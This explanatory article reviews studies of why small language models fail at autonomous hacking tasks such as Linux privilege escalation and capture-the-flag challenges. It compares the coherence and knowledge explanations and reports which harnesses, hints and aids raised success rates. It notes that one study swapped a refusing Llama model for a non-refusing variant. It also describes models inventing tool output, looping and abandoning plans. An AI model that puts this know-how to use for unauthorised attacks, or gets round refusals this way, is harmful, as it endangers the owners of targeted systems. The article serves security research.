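# Why smaller AI models fail in long autonomous hacking attempts

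## How a language model attempts a hack on its own, and two explanations of why small ones fail

In autonomous hacking, a language model tries to break into a computer system without a human choosing the steps. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. When connected to a computer, it can write commands as well as prose. Authorised break-ins are called penetration testing, and much of the research grew out of efforts to automate it.

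Frontier models, the most capable of their time, run in data centres, where their developers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. A small model runs on one consumer graphics card, where nobody can supervise it, and in most studies has fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When researchers set small models to break into test systems, the models mostly fail, and in recognisable ways. Transfer is the arrival in small models of an ability first seen in frontier models, and how soon it happens depends on why the small models fail.

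Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not necessarily small. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models of 9 billion parameters each with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion. A company can run GLM-5.2 privately on data-centre hardware, but the model is too large for a gaming PC.

### The loop

A language model cannot operate a computer by itself. Another program, the harness, sends the model a description of the goal, runs the command the model writes on the test system, and returns the output to the model. A round consists of one call to the model and the execution of its commands. Rounds repeat until the model succeeds, stops or reaches a limit. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) allowed 40 rounds in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*. The transcript is the full record of a run, including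 the model's text, its commands and their output.

The model keeps nothing between rounds, so the harness sends it the history again each time. The model can use only what fits into its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Probst and colleagues capped it at roughly 8,000 tokens because memory is usually the scarce resource on local hardware. A long file listing can fill a good part of that window. When the history outgrows it, a harness may cut the oldest text, keep every command but only the latest output, or have the model write a summary and continue from there. Any of these methods can remove a password found twenty rounds earlier.

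A model can also fail to use a finding that is still in its context window. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent (a model working in such a loop) that received the string it was looking for in the middle of a long output, then summarised the output without mentioning the string.

The harness, the program around the model, also affects how well the model does. Suvarna and colleagues ran one 9-billion-parameter model in four harnesses on the same 100 general computing tasks, and its average score ranged from 25% to 43%. Some failures that look like the model's are therefore caused by the harness.

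### The phases of an attack

An attack starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines exist, what software they run and who has accounts on them. In exploitation, the attacker uses a weakness in the software or its settings to gain access. That access is often only an ordinary user's, so the attacker then attempts privilege escalation, which means gaining administrator rights on the same machine. With those rights, the attacker can collect passwords, move to other machines and repeat much of the cycle there. A standard catalogue of attack methods, published by MITRE, lists fourteen tactics, but these four phases are enough to follow the experiments.

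Few tests cover all four. Probst and colleagues started their models with an ordinary account and tested only privilege escalation. A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the player retrieves a hidden string, and it may take only a step or two. An attack on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, can take dozens of steps.

Long attack chains require judgement as well as technique. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how human testers search broadly for anything that might be open, follow the most promising path in depth, and keep deciding whether to abandon it.

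### Four errors

Four errors recur in transcripts of failed runs. An invented run against a practice server shows what each looks like.

In context loss, the model acts as if an earlier finding or decision in the same run had not occurred. For example, in round 5 the model opens a notes file and reads the password of a user named Maria. In round 22 it writes, "No credentials so far. I will search for passwords." Deng and colleagues found real cases in which agents had lost login details from reconnaissance by the time they needed them for exploitation.

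A repeated failed command is one that the model issues again, unchanged or nearly so, after it has failed. In round 8, the model tries to open a backup folder and gets "Permission denied". It makes the same request in rounds 9, 10 and 11 and gets the same reply each time. Trying the folder again would be sensible after logging in as Maria, so Suvarna and colleagues count a repetition only if nothing material has changed in the meantime.

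Invented tool output is text that the model writes as if a tool had returned it. In round 13, the model requests a login and, before the harness returns anything, writes "Login successful, administrator rights granted." The real reply is "Login failed." If the invented line stays in the history, the model may build on it in later rounds.

An abandoned plan is a workable line of attack that the model drops before testing or finishing it. For example, in round 16 the model writes, "The nightly backup job looks promising. I will examine it next." In round 17 it starts listing web pages instead, and it never mentions the backup job again. *MazeRunner* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, classifies this as "premature abandonment" and distinguishes it from "clue forgetting", its term for context loss.

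### Coherence or knowledge

One explanation for these errors is weak long-horizon coherence, meaning that the model struggles to keep its goal, findings and plan consistent over many steps. On this view, it could carry out each step if asked for it separately, but it loses track of the task over forty rounds. The other explanation is that the model loops and wanders because it lacks security knowledge, such as which weaknesses exist, how to recognise them and how attackers exploit them. Both are hypotheses, and both can be true of the same model.

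A model can lose coherence even when it has the knowledge and the plan it needs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) supplied both in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn told them which word to look up so they could add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. These models had to answer without reasoning first; models that reasoned before answering lasted much longer. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-stage security scenarios, is based on a similar observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must put them in sequence or repair their own errors.

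The two explanations lead to different forecasts about whether training on other tasks will improve hacking. Coherence is not specific to hacking. Developers train models on long programming and office tasks, and if that training teaches small models to keep track of their findings and plans, they should also get better at hacking, even if nobody trains them on attacks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) saw a change of this kind in larger models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 version with those of a later model and found the later one markedly better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. Deng and colleagues are less hopeful about general progress, arguing that failures of planning and memory persist largely regardless of the model and that designers have to deal with them in the harness.

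A small model would gain knowledge one class of weakness at a time. It may learn one class from examples in its training data, or through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, and still fail on the next. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports such a pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model, whose remaining failures after training all fell on the one family of weaknesses that the researchers had withheld. These gains need not be slow, though. With retrieval, the harness looks up reference documents during the run and passes the relevant passages to the model, so connecting a library can make a large amount of missing knowledge available at once.

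### Why a transcript does not settle the question

It is hard to choose between the explanations by counting errors in transcripts, because either could produce repeated commands. The harness requires a command in every round, so a model with no idea what to do next still has to write something, and often the most likely output is what it wrote before. *PenTest2.0* (2025) describes runs in which GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, kept proposing valid commands that achieved nothing, although the target had a workable way in. The model may have lost track of what it had tried, or it may not have known the way in. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) treats reissued commands as an indicator of poor context retention and absent plan tracking, which is a natural reading but still an inference.

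In one run from *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), an agent built on a Kimi model spent roughly the first two-thirds of the run redoing analyses as though it had never done them. The paper counts at least three instances of context loss, but attributes the final failure to the agent misreading output and not finding the route to a solution.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the objection general: a label that someone assigns to a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. The step where a failure becomes visible may not even be the step that decided the outcome, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out, and the UK AI Security Institute attaches a similar caution to stalled runs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models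 on Cyber?*

To find out why an attempt failed, researchers have to change something and run it again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want them to freeze a run midway, alter only the history the model sees (for example, by repairing its earlier errors) and let it continue. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples a single step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Such experiments are easy to get wrong. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own tests, restored copies of a paused environment had the same checksum as the original but still diverged from the live run in 20 of 24 cases, because the copies had not kept the position of a random-number generator. Coarser changes are easier to make, and a small calculation shows what we can learn from them.

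### A 20-step attack

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and every one of them must succeed. Model A has the knowledge for every step but makes occasional errors, so it succeeds at each with probability 0.97, independently of the others. It finishes a run with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The chance that ten separate attempts all fail is about 4 in 10,000, so Model A is almost certain to finish at least once in ten. Model B makes no such errors but lacks the knowledge to do step 13, so it fails every run, however many times it tries.

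Pass@k captures this difference by measuring the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. For a single task with success probability q per attempt, the expected value is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Given n recorded attempts with c successes, the usual estimate is the chance that k of them chosen at random include at least one success, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Model A goes from 0.54 at pass@1 to 0.9996 at pass@10, while Model B stays at zero.

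Real results are harder to interpret. In 32 attempts at each of two terminal tasks, one of Suvarna and colleagues' small models solved the first once and the second never, while GLM-5.2 solved them 29 and 26 times. The single success proves that the small model could solve the first task, but the zero doesn't prove that it couldn't solve the second. If A's success rate per step fell from 0.97 to 0.8, it would finish 1.2% of runs and have only an 11% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs. It is therefore hard to tell from ten failed attempts whether a model lacks the necessary knowledge or is just very careless.

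The formula for A is also a simplification. Sinha and colleagues, who use it for illustration, assume that accuracy per step stays constant and that the model never corrects an error. But in their own experiments, accuracy fell as runs went on, partly because errors already in the history made further errors more likely. And in hacking, a failed command often does no harm beyond using up a round. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted one set of software and reasoning tasks well, but he warned that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide the true pattern.

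Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that warning under stated assumptions. A curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, cannot separate errors that build up within a task from differences between tasks. Repeated runs of the same task help, as models A and B show. Suppose a model succeeds in 54% of all runs on a set of tasks. If every task is like the one A faced, two runs of the same task both succeed 0.54² of the time, or about 29%. If the model is like B, and 54% of the tasks contain no step it does not know, both runs succeed 54% of the time, because it always solves those tasks and never solves the others. Zhao argues that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to learn how errors grow within a task.

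### What each explanation expects from an experiment

More attempts are one of six changes that an experimenter can make without opening up the model.

| Change | If coherence is the problem | If knowledge is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Some get through | Still none, apart from lucky guesses |
| More rounds | Time to recover from slips, unless the model loops | Little gain, unless blind search finds the missing step |
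| A hint | Little gain | Large gain, if the model did not know where to look |
| Supplied knowledge | Little gain | Large gain |
| Better memory | Large gain | Little gain |
| A shorter task | Gain with every step removed | No gain until the unknown step goes |

The two models differ most clearly on a shorter task. Cutting the attack from 20 steps to 5 raises A's success rate from 54% to 86%. B still fails every time if the five steps include step 13, but otherwise it always succeeds.

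Hints are harder to interpret. In Probst and colleagues' experiments, a hint is a short remark that directs the model to the relevant part of the system without containing a command or a solution. It supplies knowledge, but it also shortens the search, leaving the model fewer chances to lose track of earlier steps. Allowing more rounds is the weakest of the six tests, since it gives a model that has lost track time to recover and one that lacks knowledge time to find the answer by chance.

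The causes can also interact. Suppose model C has a 0.97 probability of success at each of 19 steps and a one-in-ten chance of guessing the remaining step correctly. It finishes 5.6% of runs. With perfect coherence but the same gap in its knowledge, it would finish 10%. If it instead learned the missing step and performed it as reliably as the others, it would finish 54%. With both improvements, it would finish every run. An experimenter who tried only better memory would see a gain of about four points and might conclude that coherence hardly matters, even though the same improvement adds 46 points once the model has learned the missing step. Probst and colleagues saw something similar in their small models, where hints and technical aids together produced a far larger gain than the sum of their separate gains.

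A lack of knowledge can also cause forgetting, because the model issues more commands that fail. Their output fills the context window and pushes out earlier text, such as the password from round 5.

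## What transcript counts blame: lost context or missing knowledge

Despite these problems, several research groups have read transcripts of failed runs and counted the causes they assigned to the failures. Two groups ranked lost context as the most common cause, and a third attributes much of what looks like missing knowledge to lost context. Two others ranked missing knowledge or poor understanding first. All five tested models that run in data centres, so their counts are only indirect evidence about small models.

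### Two tables with lost context at the top

The oldest count comes from Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PENTESTGPT*, an earlier paper by the group behind *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* They took 13 practice machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub, divided the work of hacking them into 182 sub-tasks, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Certified penetration testers took the place of a harness. They typed in whatever the chatbot proposed, under instructions not to correct even obvious errors, and reported the results back until it succeeded or reached a dead end. GPT-4 broke into five of the machines, Bard into two and GPT-3.5 into one. The researchers sorted the reasons for failure in 195 trials as follows.

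| Reason for failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| False command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread scan output | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
| Could not craft a valid exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The labels add up to 285 across 195 trials, so some trials have more than one. The most common is lost context, which applies to 74 trials, or 38%. Deng and colleagues blame the limited context window. They give GPT-4's window as 32,000 tokens in one place and 8,000 in another, a discrepancy that matters because a conversation too long for the smaller window may fit easily into the larger. They also saw the chatbots focus on the most recent topic and neglect openings they had found earlier, which a larger window would not necessarily fix.

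GPT-4 lost context least often of the three and most often failed to craft an exploit. One plausible reason is that a model that loses context less often reaches harder steps and fails there. If so, the counts depend partly on how far each run got.

Deng and colleagues also tried a remedy, a harness called PentestGPT that maintains a tree of finished and open tasks, separates strategy from writing commands, and condenses long outputs. It completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. The gain fits the coherence explanation, although the harness changed several things at once.

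Judging by the failure labels, larger context windows did not remove the problem. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two open-weight models with 128,000-token windows, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers ran each model five times on a set of basic network-security tasks, 220 runs in all, and sorted 203 failures by cause and phase. The table combines the counts for both models.

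| Cause of failure | Reconnaissance | Scanning | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost session context | 46 | 9 | 31 | 86 |
| Failed tool | 3 | 17 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong command parameter | 7 | 18 | 14 | 39 |
| Misread output | 7 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Deadlock | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All failures | 71 | 54 | 78 | 203 |

Lost context accounts for 42% of the 203 failures. The larger model did no better than the smaller one, with 47 of its 103 failures due to lost context, compared with 39 of 100. The published figures give no cause for one exploitation failure, so the causes add up to 202.

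Lost context accounts for 65% of the failures in reconnaissance, compared with 17% in scanning and 40% in exploitation. This is odd, because if models forget when the window fills up, they should rarely do so in reconnaissance, when a run has barely begun. Kong and colleagues say that in this phase the models often struggled to understand the initial task description, and so did not run the thorough scan it called for. Those models misread an instruction rather than forgetting a finding. For exploitation, Kong and colleagues describe models that forgot machines they had scanned earlier, which is context loss in the sense used here, but only 31 of the 86 cases belong to that phase.

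The paper's harness, also called VulnBot, assigns each phase to a separate agent and passes summaries between them. With it, the larger Llama model completed 30.3% of the tasks in the full benchmark, up from 9.1%. As with PentestGPT, the result is consistent with a memory problem, but the harness also adds planning and error checking.

Since 2023, context windows have grown, and programs now enter the commands that human testers used to type. Deng's group has labelled another 200 transcripts for its 2026 paper. The original PentestGPT may no longer have an advantage over GPT-4 alone. When a team at Virginia Tech tested it in 2025, its completion rates over seven kinds of task averaged 69%, slightly below the 73% for GPT-4 alone.

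### From labels to root causes

That comparison comes from *From Capabilities to Performance*, in which the Virginia Tech team also tried to trace visible failures to their causes. The team ran GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as single agents. It also tested PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, three modular agents that used GPT-4 and divided the work among several components.

In one class of failure, the agent missed a task or could not do it, such as when it ignored a useful hint or made no progress on privilege escalation. The team attributes half of these failures to the limits of the context window and only 8% to gaps in knowledge. It attributes another 30% to a tendency to answer regardless of the circumstances, and 12% to a lack of checks on the environment. It attributes 68% of the agent's loops to prompts with no clear stop condition and 22% to modules that did not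 share information.

These shares can't be as exact as they look. The paper defines its surface labels but gives no procedure for assigning root causes and no comparison between labellers. Some of the causes would not be visible in a transcript. For malformed commands, the team separates "token-level drift" (30%) from randomness in sampling (13%), but telling those apart would require sampling the same step many times.

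The surface labels provide firmer evidence about loops. AutoAttacker got stuck in loops at a rate of 50%, while GPT-4 on its own never did. Since AutoAttacker runs on GPT-4, the difference must come from the harness or how it uses the model. The loops are therefore not evidence of what GPT-4 remembers or knows.

The team also added five aids to the modular agents, one at a time. A shared memory raised the share of sub-tasks completed by 12 percentage points for AutoAttacker, 14 for PentestGPT and 4 for PenHeal. Letting the agents revise their plans after a failure added 27, 11 and 20 points respectively. These gains support the coherence explanation, but none of the five aids supplied security knowledge, so the experiment can't show which explanation is stronger. The starting points are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, since PentestGPT begins at 41% here but averages 69%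 in the main results.

### A judge that finds missing knowledge

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the labeller and reached a different conclusion in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*. They tested seven models on 50 capture-the-flag challenges in areas such as cryptography, web attacks and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). All the models ran in D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planner sets the strategy and hands tasks to executors.

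The labelling system, CTFJudge, runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It condenses an expert's written solution and the agent's transcript into separate lists of steps, then compares the two. For each unsolved challenge, it assigns one or more of 21 causes of failure. "Knowledge or Domain Expertise Gap" was the most frequent, followed by failure to develop an exploit and insufficient reconnaissance. Faulty delegation between planner and executors was among the rarest.

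Llama 4 Maverick received the most failure labels and Claude 4 Sonnet the fewest, largely because the models left different numbers of challenges unsolved: 12 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30 for GPT-4.1, 36 for Qwen 3 (235 billion parameters), 39 for DeepSeek V3 and 46 for Llama 4 Maverick. The mix of causes within each model is more informative. A few causes dominated in the six weaker models, while Claude's failures were spread fairly evenly across causes, with no large excess of knowledge gaps.

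CTFJudge also scored every run on six skills, and those scores don't fit its labels well. Failed runs scored about the same as solved runs on understanding the weakness and thorough reconnaissance, but much lower on exploitation method, efficiency and adaptability. If most failed runs had lacked knowledge of the weakness itself, the score for understanding it should have fallen too. The missing knowledge may have been about how to exploit a weakness rather than how to recognise it, but weak coherence would also produce poor adaptability and wasted effort.

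Shao and colleagues do not report checking these labels against human labels. One of their examples shows that a failure may come from neither lost context nor missing knowledge. DeepSeek V3 correctly turned a file of numbers into a QR code and tried two ways of reading it, but failed because the test environment supported neither.

### Giving up and running out of budget

The most detailed evidence on abandoned plans comes from *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, again in D-CIPHER. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF and 61 from NYU-CTF, which is harder. Four of the models also ran with three alternative prompting strategies.

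The researchers took the reason each run ended from its log, so this part of the count needed no judgement. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ran out of budget, 25% ended because the model gave up, and 19% reached the limit on planning rounds. Tool errors and forced shutdowns accounted for the rest. The reasons varied by model. Codex, OpenAI's version of GPT-5.3 for programming, gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95%. Giving up can also account for a larger share of failures in a newer version, rising from 2% in GPT-5 to 24% in GPT-5.4.

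Codex's behavior is the closest match to the abandoned plan described earlier. It reached more stages of the work per run than any other model but had the lowest success rate, 45%. In the transcripts the researchers read, it wrote working scripts and used its analysis tools well, then stopped before producing the flag, the hidden string.

Pushing Codex to keep working rescued few of its failed runs, which suggests that most had not failed because it dropped plans it could have finished. With settings that encouraged persistence, Codex solved 15% of 47 earlier failures. When it was also forbidden to give up, it solved 10% of 41. Many of the other runs continued until they hit the round limit. More resources did little for other models. When the budget rose from $3 to $5 per challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14% of 28 earlier failures and GPT-5 solved 10% of 29. Increasing the planning rounds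 from 30 to 50 rescued one of nine GPT-5 runs.

Benkraouda and colleagues interpret this as a lack of competence rather than resources. Part of that interpretation is well supported, since most of these runs did not fail for lack of a little more money or time. The effect of extra resources may be even smaller than the figures suggest, because the researchers made only one attempt under each setting, and a second attempt with nothing changed might have solved some of the same challenges.

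But the test measured only whether the model solved a challenge under the new settings, so it does not show that the lines of attack the model had dropped would have failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's method of continuing a frozen run would test that more directly.

A model can also reach the limit of its competence without lacking security knowledge. It may be stuck in a loop, for example, which a larger budget won't fix. Repetition in the NYU-CTF runs was measured with Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen solved run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, minus the chance that it scores lower. Cliff's delta for repeated commands ranged from −0.36 to −0.48, so repetition was clearly more common in failed runs. For the step from analysing a program to building a solver (a script that computes the answer), it ranged from +0.22 to +0.38, so that step was more common in solved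 runs. Failed runs also lasted much longer, a median of 12.2 minutes against 1.9, so some of the repetition may be a result of being stuck rather than its cause.

### Where solved and unsolved runs part

To see where runs go wrong, Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages, ending with submitting the right flag. On NYU-CTF, runs reached each of the first seven stages at these rates.

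| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of file | 100% | 99% |
| Map the program's structure | 64% | 82% |
| Understand how it branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| State what a valid input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |

The figures do not fall steadily because a run can skip a stage. Solved runs first pull ahead of unsolved ones at recognising the core algorithm. This is largely a matter of knowledge, because someone who has seen an encryption routine before will recognise its loops and constants. Stating the conditions for a valid input depends more on careful reasoning about the particular program. The researchers call the bottleneck "comprehension", which covers both skills.

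More than half of the unsolved runs produced some kind of solver. The table does not show how many of those solvers were close to working, so we can't use it to calculate the share of good plans that models abandoned.

The pattern reverses on picoCTF, where unsolved runs reached nearly every stage more often than solved ones. Many picoCTF challenges can be solved with shortcuts, and models may have solved some of the others from memory. Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly when given only the challenge descriptions, without any files. None of the models tested this way reproduced a complete NYU-CTF flag.

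The stage verdicts are better checked than the labels in the other studies. Fixed rules decide most of the mechanical stages, such as whether a solver exists. A language model judges comprehension without access to the run's outcome, and must quote evidence for every stage it credits. One of the researchers, who had eight years' experience in reverse engineering, independently labelled 15 runs. These labels matched the verdicts in 94% of 120 decisions, and in 88% of the 60 made by the language model. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, for stating what a valid input must satisfy. In six of the seven disagreements, the model withheld credit that the researcher gave. The sample is small, but errors on this scale are unlikely to explain a 30-point gap in algorithm recognition. The check did not test the explanations for why runs stopped where they did.

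The prompting strategies also provide a rough test of memory. In one, called a ledger, the planner was told to keep a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. On NYU-CTF, the ledger raised the success rate of Opus 4.7 from 48% to 55% and that of Codex from 28% to 31%, but lowered GPT-5's from 39% to 34% and GPT-5.4's from 34% to 27%. Asking for a written thought before each action helped all four models, with GPT-5.4 rising to 46%. Some of these differences amount to only a few challenges, and the harness didn't force the planner to keep its ledger up to date. Still, the ledger should have helped more if forgotten findings had been the main obstacle.

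### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how finely each group divided its categories. The *PENTESTGPT* table has a single category for lost context but splits failures that might reflect missing knowledge into false commands, misread scans, misread code and the inability to craft an exploit. Those four account for 166 of the 285 labels, compared with 119 for lost context and deadlock combined. Regrouping Kong and colleagues' table the same way produces a tie, with misread output, failed tools and wrong parameters totaling 97, the same as lost context and deadlock.

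The regrouping is crude, since a wrong parameter can be a slip and a tool can fail for reasons outside the model. But if such a small change alters the ranking, the ranking is weak evidence. CTFJudge has the opposite problem, because its category for knowledge gaps is broad enough to apply alongside almost any other cause, and a run may receive several labels.

The label also depends on how the labeller reads the transcript. CTFJudge compares each failed run with an expert's solution. A failed run nearly always lacks something in the solution, and it is easy to describe that as missing knowledge. One of Shao and colleagues' cases involved a program that treated its input as a knight's moves on a chessboard. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, never took the program apart and kept ordering basic checks until its planning rounds ran out. The researchers attributed the failure to "fundamental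 gaps" in reverse-engineering ability. Someone reading the same transcript for coherence could have called the failure a loop, which would also be accurate.

In the 2023 study, by contrast, people relayed every result to the chatbot, so they could easily notice when it ignored something they had reported. The published failure tables in *PENTESTGPT* and *VulnBot* don't include a measure of agreement between labellers, so readers can't tell how often someone else would have chosen the same cause.

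Some labels also name only a symptom, such as "deadlock", "stuck in a loop" or "budget exhausted". Exit reasons are the most reliable data in Benkraouda and colleagues' study because they come straight from the logs, but they are the least informative about why an attempt failed.

The tasks also differ. The machines in the 2023 study averaged 14 sub-tasks each, and a detail from the first might matter in the tenth. A reverse-engineering challenge usually centres on one program, and an agent that forgets a detail can look at the file again. Successful runs are also short, with 70% of solves across the nine models taking less than two minutes. Failed runs last longer and leave more room for forgetting, but D-CIPHER's division between planner and executors may keep long outputs from filling the planner's history. Both studies that emphasise knowledge or comprehension used D-CIPHER, so the harness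 may have prevented some memory failures that would otherwise have been counted.

Context size probably contributes, but it cannot explain everything, because Kong and colleagues still counted lost context as the most common failure with windows of 128,000 tokens. It may matter more for small models than these later studies suggest, because the context cap Probst and colleagues set for their local models is about the same size as the window Deng and colleagues gave for GPT-3.5 in 2023.

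## Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters seeking administrator rights on a Linux machine

After reading transcripts of failed runs, Probst and colleagues ran the small models again with hints, reference material and help with reasoning, separately and together. Their results therefore bear directly on whether small models fail because they lack coherence or because they lack knowledge.

### Twelve machines with one weakness each

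Each of the 12 test machines is a separate Linux system with a single planted weakness. Three have faulty permission settings, three have weak passwords, three leave login details where an ordinary user can find them, two run scheduled tasks insecurely, and one gives the user too much control over software that runs programs in isolated containers. A run succeeds if the model gains administrator rights or identifies the administrator's password within 40 rounds.

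The researchers ran each model three times per machine in every setting and counted a machine as solved if any run succeeded. Their percentages are therefore pass@3 scores, and each machine accounts for about 8 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused requests, so they replaced it with a variant that does not refuse. Safety refusals are thus unlikely to explain its failures.

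The machines come from *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group that allowed 60 rounds but only one run per machine. Llama 3 8B solved no machines without hints and two with them. Llama 3 70B solved three without hints and four with them, and GPT-4-Turbo, then a frontier model, solved four and eight. A professional tester with seven years' experience, who spent about five minutes on each machine, solved nine without hints and two more with them. The machines are therefore not trivial, but they are within reach of a competent person working quickly.

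### Six failure modes

The list of failure modes draws on runs by GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Failure mode | What the model does | Explanation it seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| Overcomplicated commands | Chains many operations into one command that is invalid or returns nothing | Neither clearly |
| Invented actions | Calls functions that the harness does not offer | Neither |
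| No structure | Tries commands at random instead of starting with reconnaissance | Either |
| Repetition | Spends most rounds on a few commands | Coherence, with some doubt |
| Ignored output | Repeats a command although earlier output already held something useful | Coherence, with some doubt |
| Missing exploitation knowledge | Does not know a technique even when asked about it directly | Knowledge |

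Only the last of these clearly supports one explanation. A model asked directly about a technique has no long run to lose track of, so if it cannot answer, it probably doesn't know the technique.

When a model ignores output, the cause often looks like weak coherence. Happe and colleagues saw GPT-3.5-Turbo display a file containing the administrator's password several times, pick out the password, search the same file for it, and never try to log in with it. The model is unlikely to have done this because it didn't know what a password is for. In other cases, a model may ignore a line because it does not recognise its value. Either weak coherence or missing knowledge can also explain repetition.

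When a model invents an action, it is failing to follow instructions. The harness lists the available actions in every round, so neither poor memory nor a lack of security knowledge explains the error. The overcomplicated commands suggest a weak grasp of Linux, which is more basic than security knowledge. A professional tester who saw one thought the model was "faking a command".

These basic errors were common. In the 720 rounds of its unaided runs, Llama 3 8B formed only 30% of its replies correctly, and 61% contained at least one invented action. Happe and colleagues added a program that repaired the most common mistakes, which raised the usable share to 62%. About half of all rounds contained a file search, often a slight variation on an earlier one. Much of the attempt was therefore used up before memory or security knowledge could matter.

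The earlier study contains an example of an abandoned plan, which is not among the six modes. By round 21, GPT-4-Turbo had found an insecure scheduled task and tampered with it. It tried to use the result before the task next ran, failed, and spent the remaining 35 rounds looking into other scheduled tasks. It never checked the first task again, although the change had taken effect by then.

### Hints and aids

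Probst and colleagues chose five aids to counter these failures. Three contain no security knowledge. With reflection, the model analyses the latest output before choosing its next command. With step-by-step reasoning, it writes out the important facts and works from them towards a command. With a shortened history, the harness keeps every earlier command but only the most recent output. The other two supply security knowledge. One retrieves information from two public reference works on privilege escalation, and the other gives the model a checklist of common weaknesses to look for.

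The researchers tested most models unaided, with a hint, with all five aids, and with both.

| Model | Unaided | Hint | Aids | Hint and aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo 7B | 8% | 25% | 17% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 33% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 67% | Not run | Not run |

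Llama 3.1 8B solved one machine with neither a hint nor the aids, two with a hint, two with the aids, and eight with both. If the separate gains had added up, it would have solved three with both, or 25%. Five of the eight were machines it had never solved with hints alone or aids alone.

Gains combine in this way when success requires two things at once, as it did for Model C in the 20-step attack. Here, the hints show where to look, and the aids help the model turn that information into a working attack.

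It is unclear whether hints or aids matter more for Llama 3.1 8B, since adding either one when the model already has the other gains six machines. The same is roughly true of Llama 3.1 70B, which gained two machines from hints alone, one from the aids alone and eight from both, so the pattern is not limited to small models. GPT-4o mini was different, because the aids alone took it from one machine to five.

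Both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B reached GPT-4o's score with hints, but they had five aids and GPT-4o was tested only without them. GPT-4o was also much faster than Llama 3.1 8B. On the seven machines that both models solved, the median first success came in round 4 for GPT-4o and round 14 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Comparing WhiteRabbitNeo with Qwen2.5 7B gives a rough test of whether cybersecurity knowledge helps, because WhiteRabbitNeo is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on cybersecurity. With hints alone, WhiteRabbitNeo solved three machines and Qwen2.5 7B solved one, as one would expect if the extra training helped it use hints. With hints and aids, however, WhiteRabbitNeo solved five and Qwen2.5 7B solved eight. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because WhiteRabbitNeo often timed out and was built from a version of Qwen meant for programming.

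The hints vary in how much they reveal. Most of the hints listed by Happe and colleagues name only a kind of weakness, but those for the two scheduled tasks identify the file or folder involved. Another suggests that the administrator reuses a password, which leaves little to work out. The machine with the reused password was the only one that both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B solved without any help.

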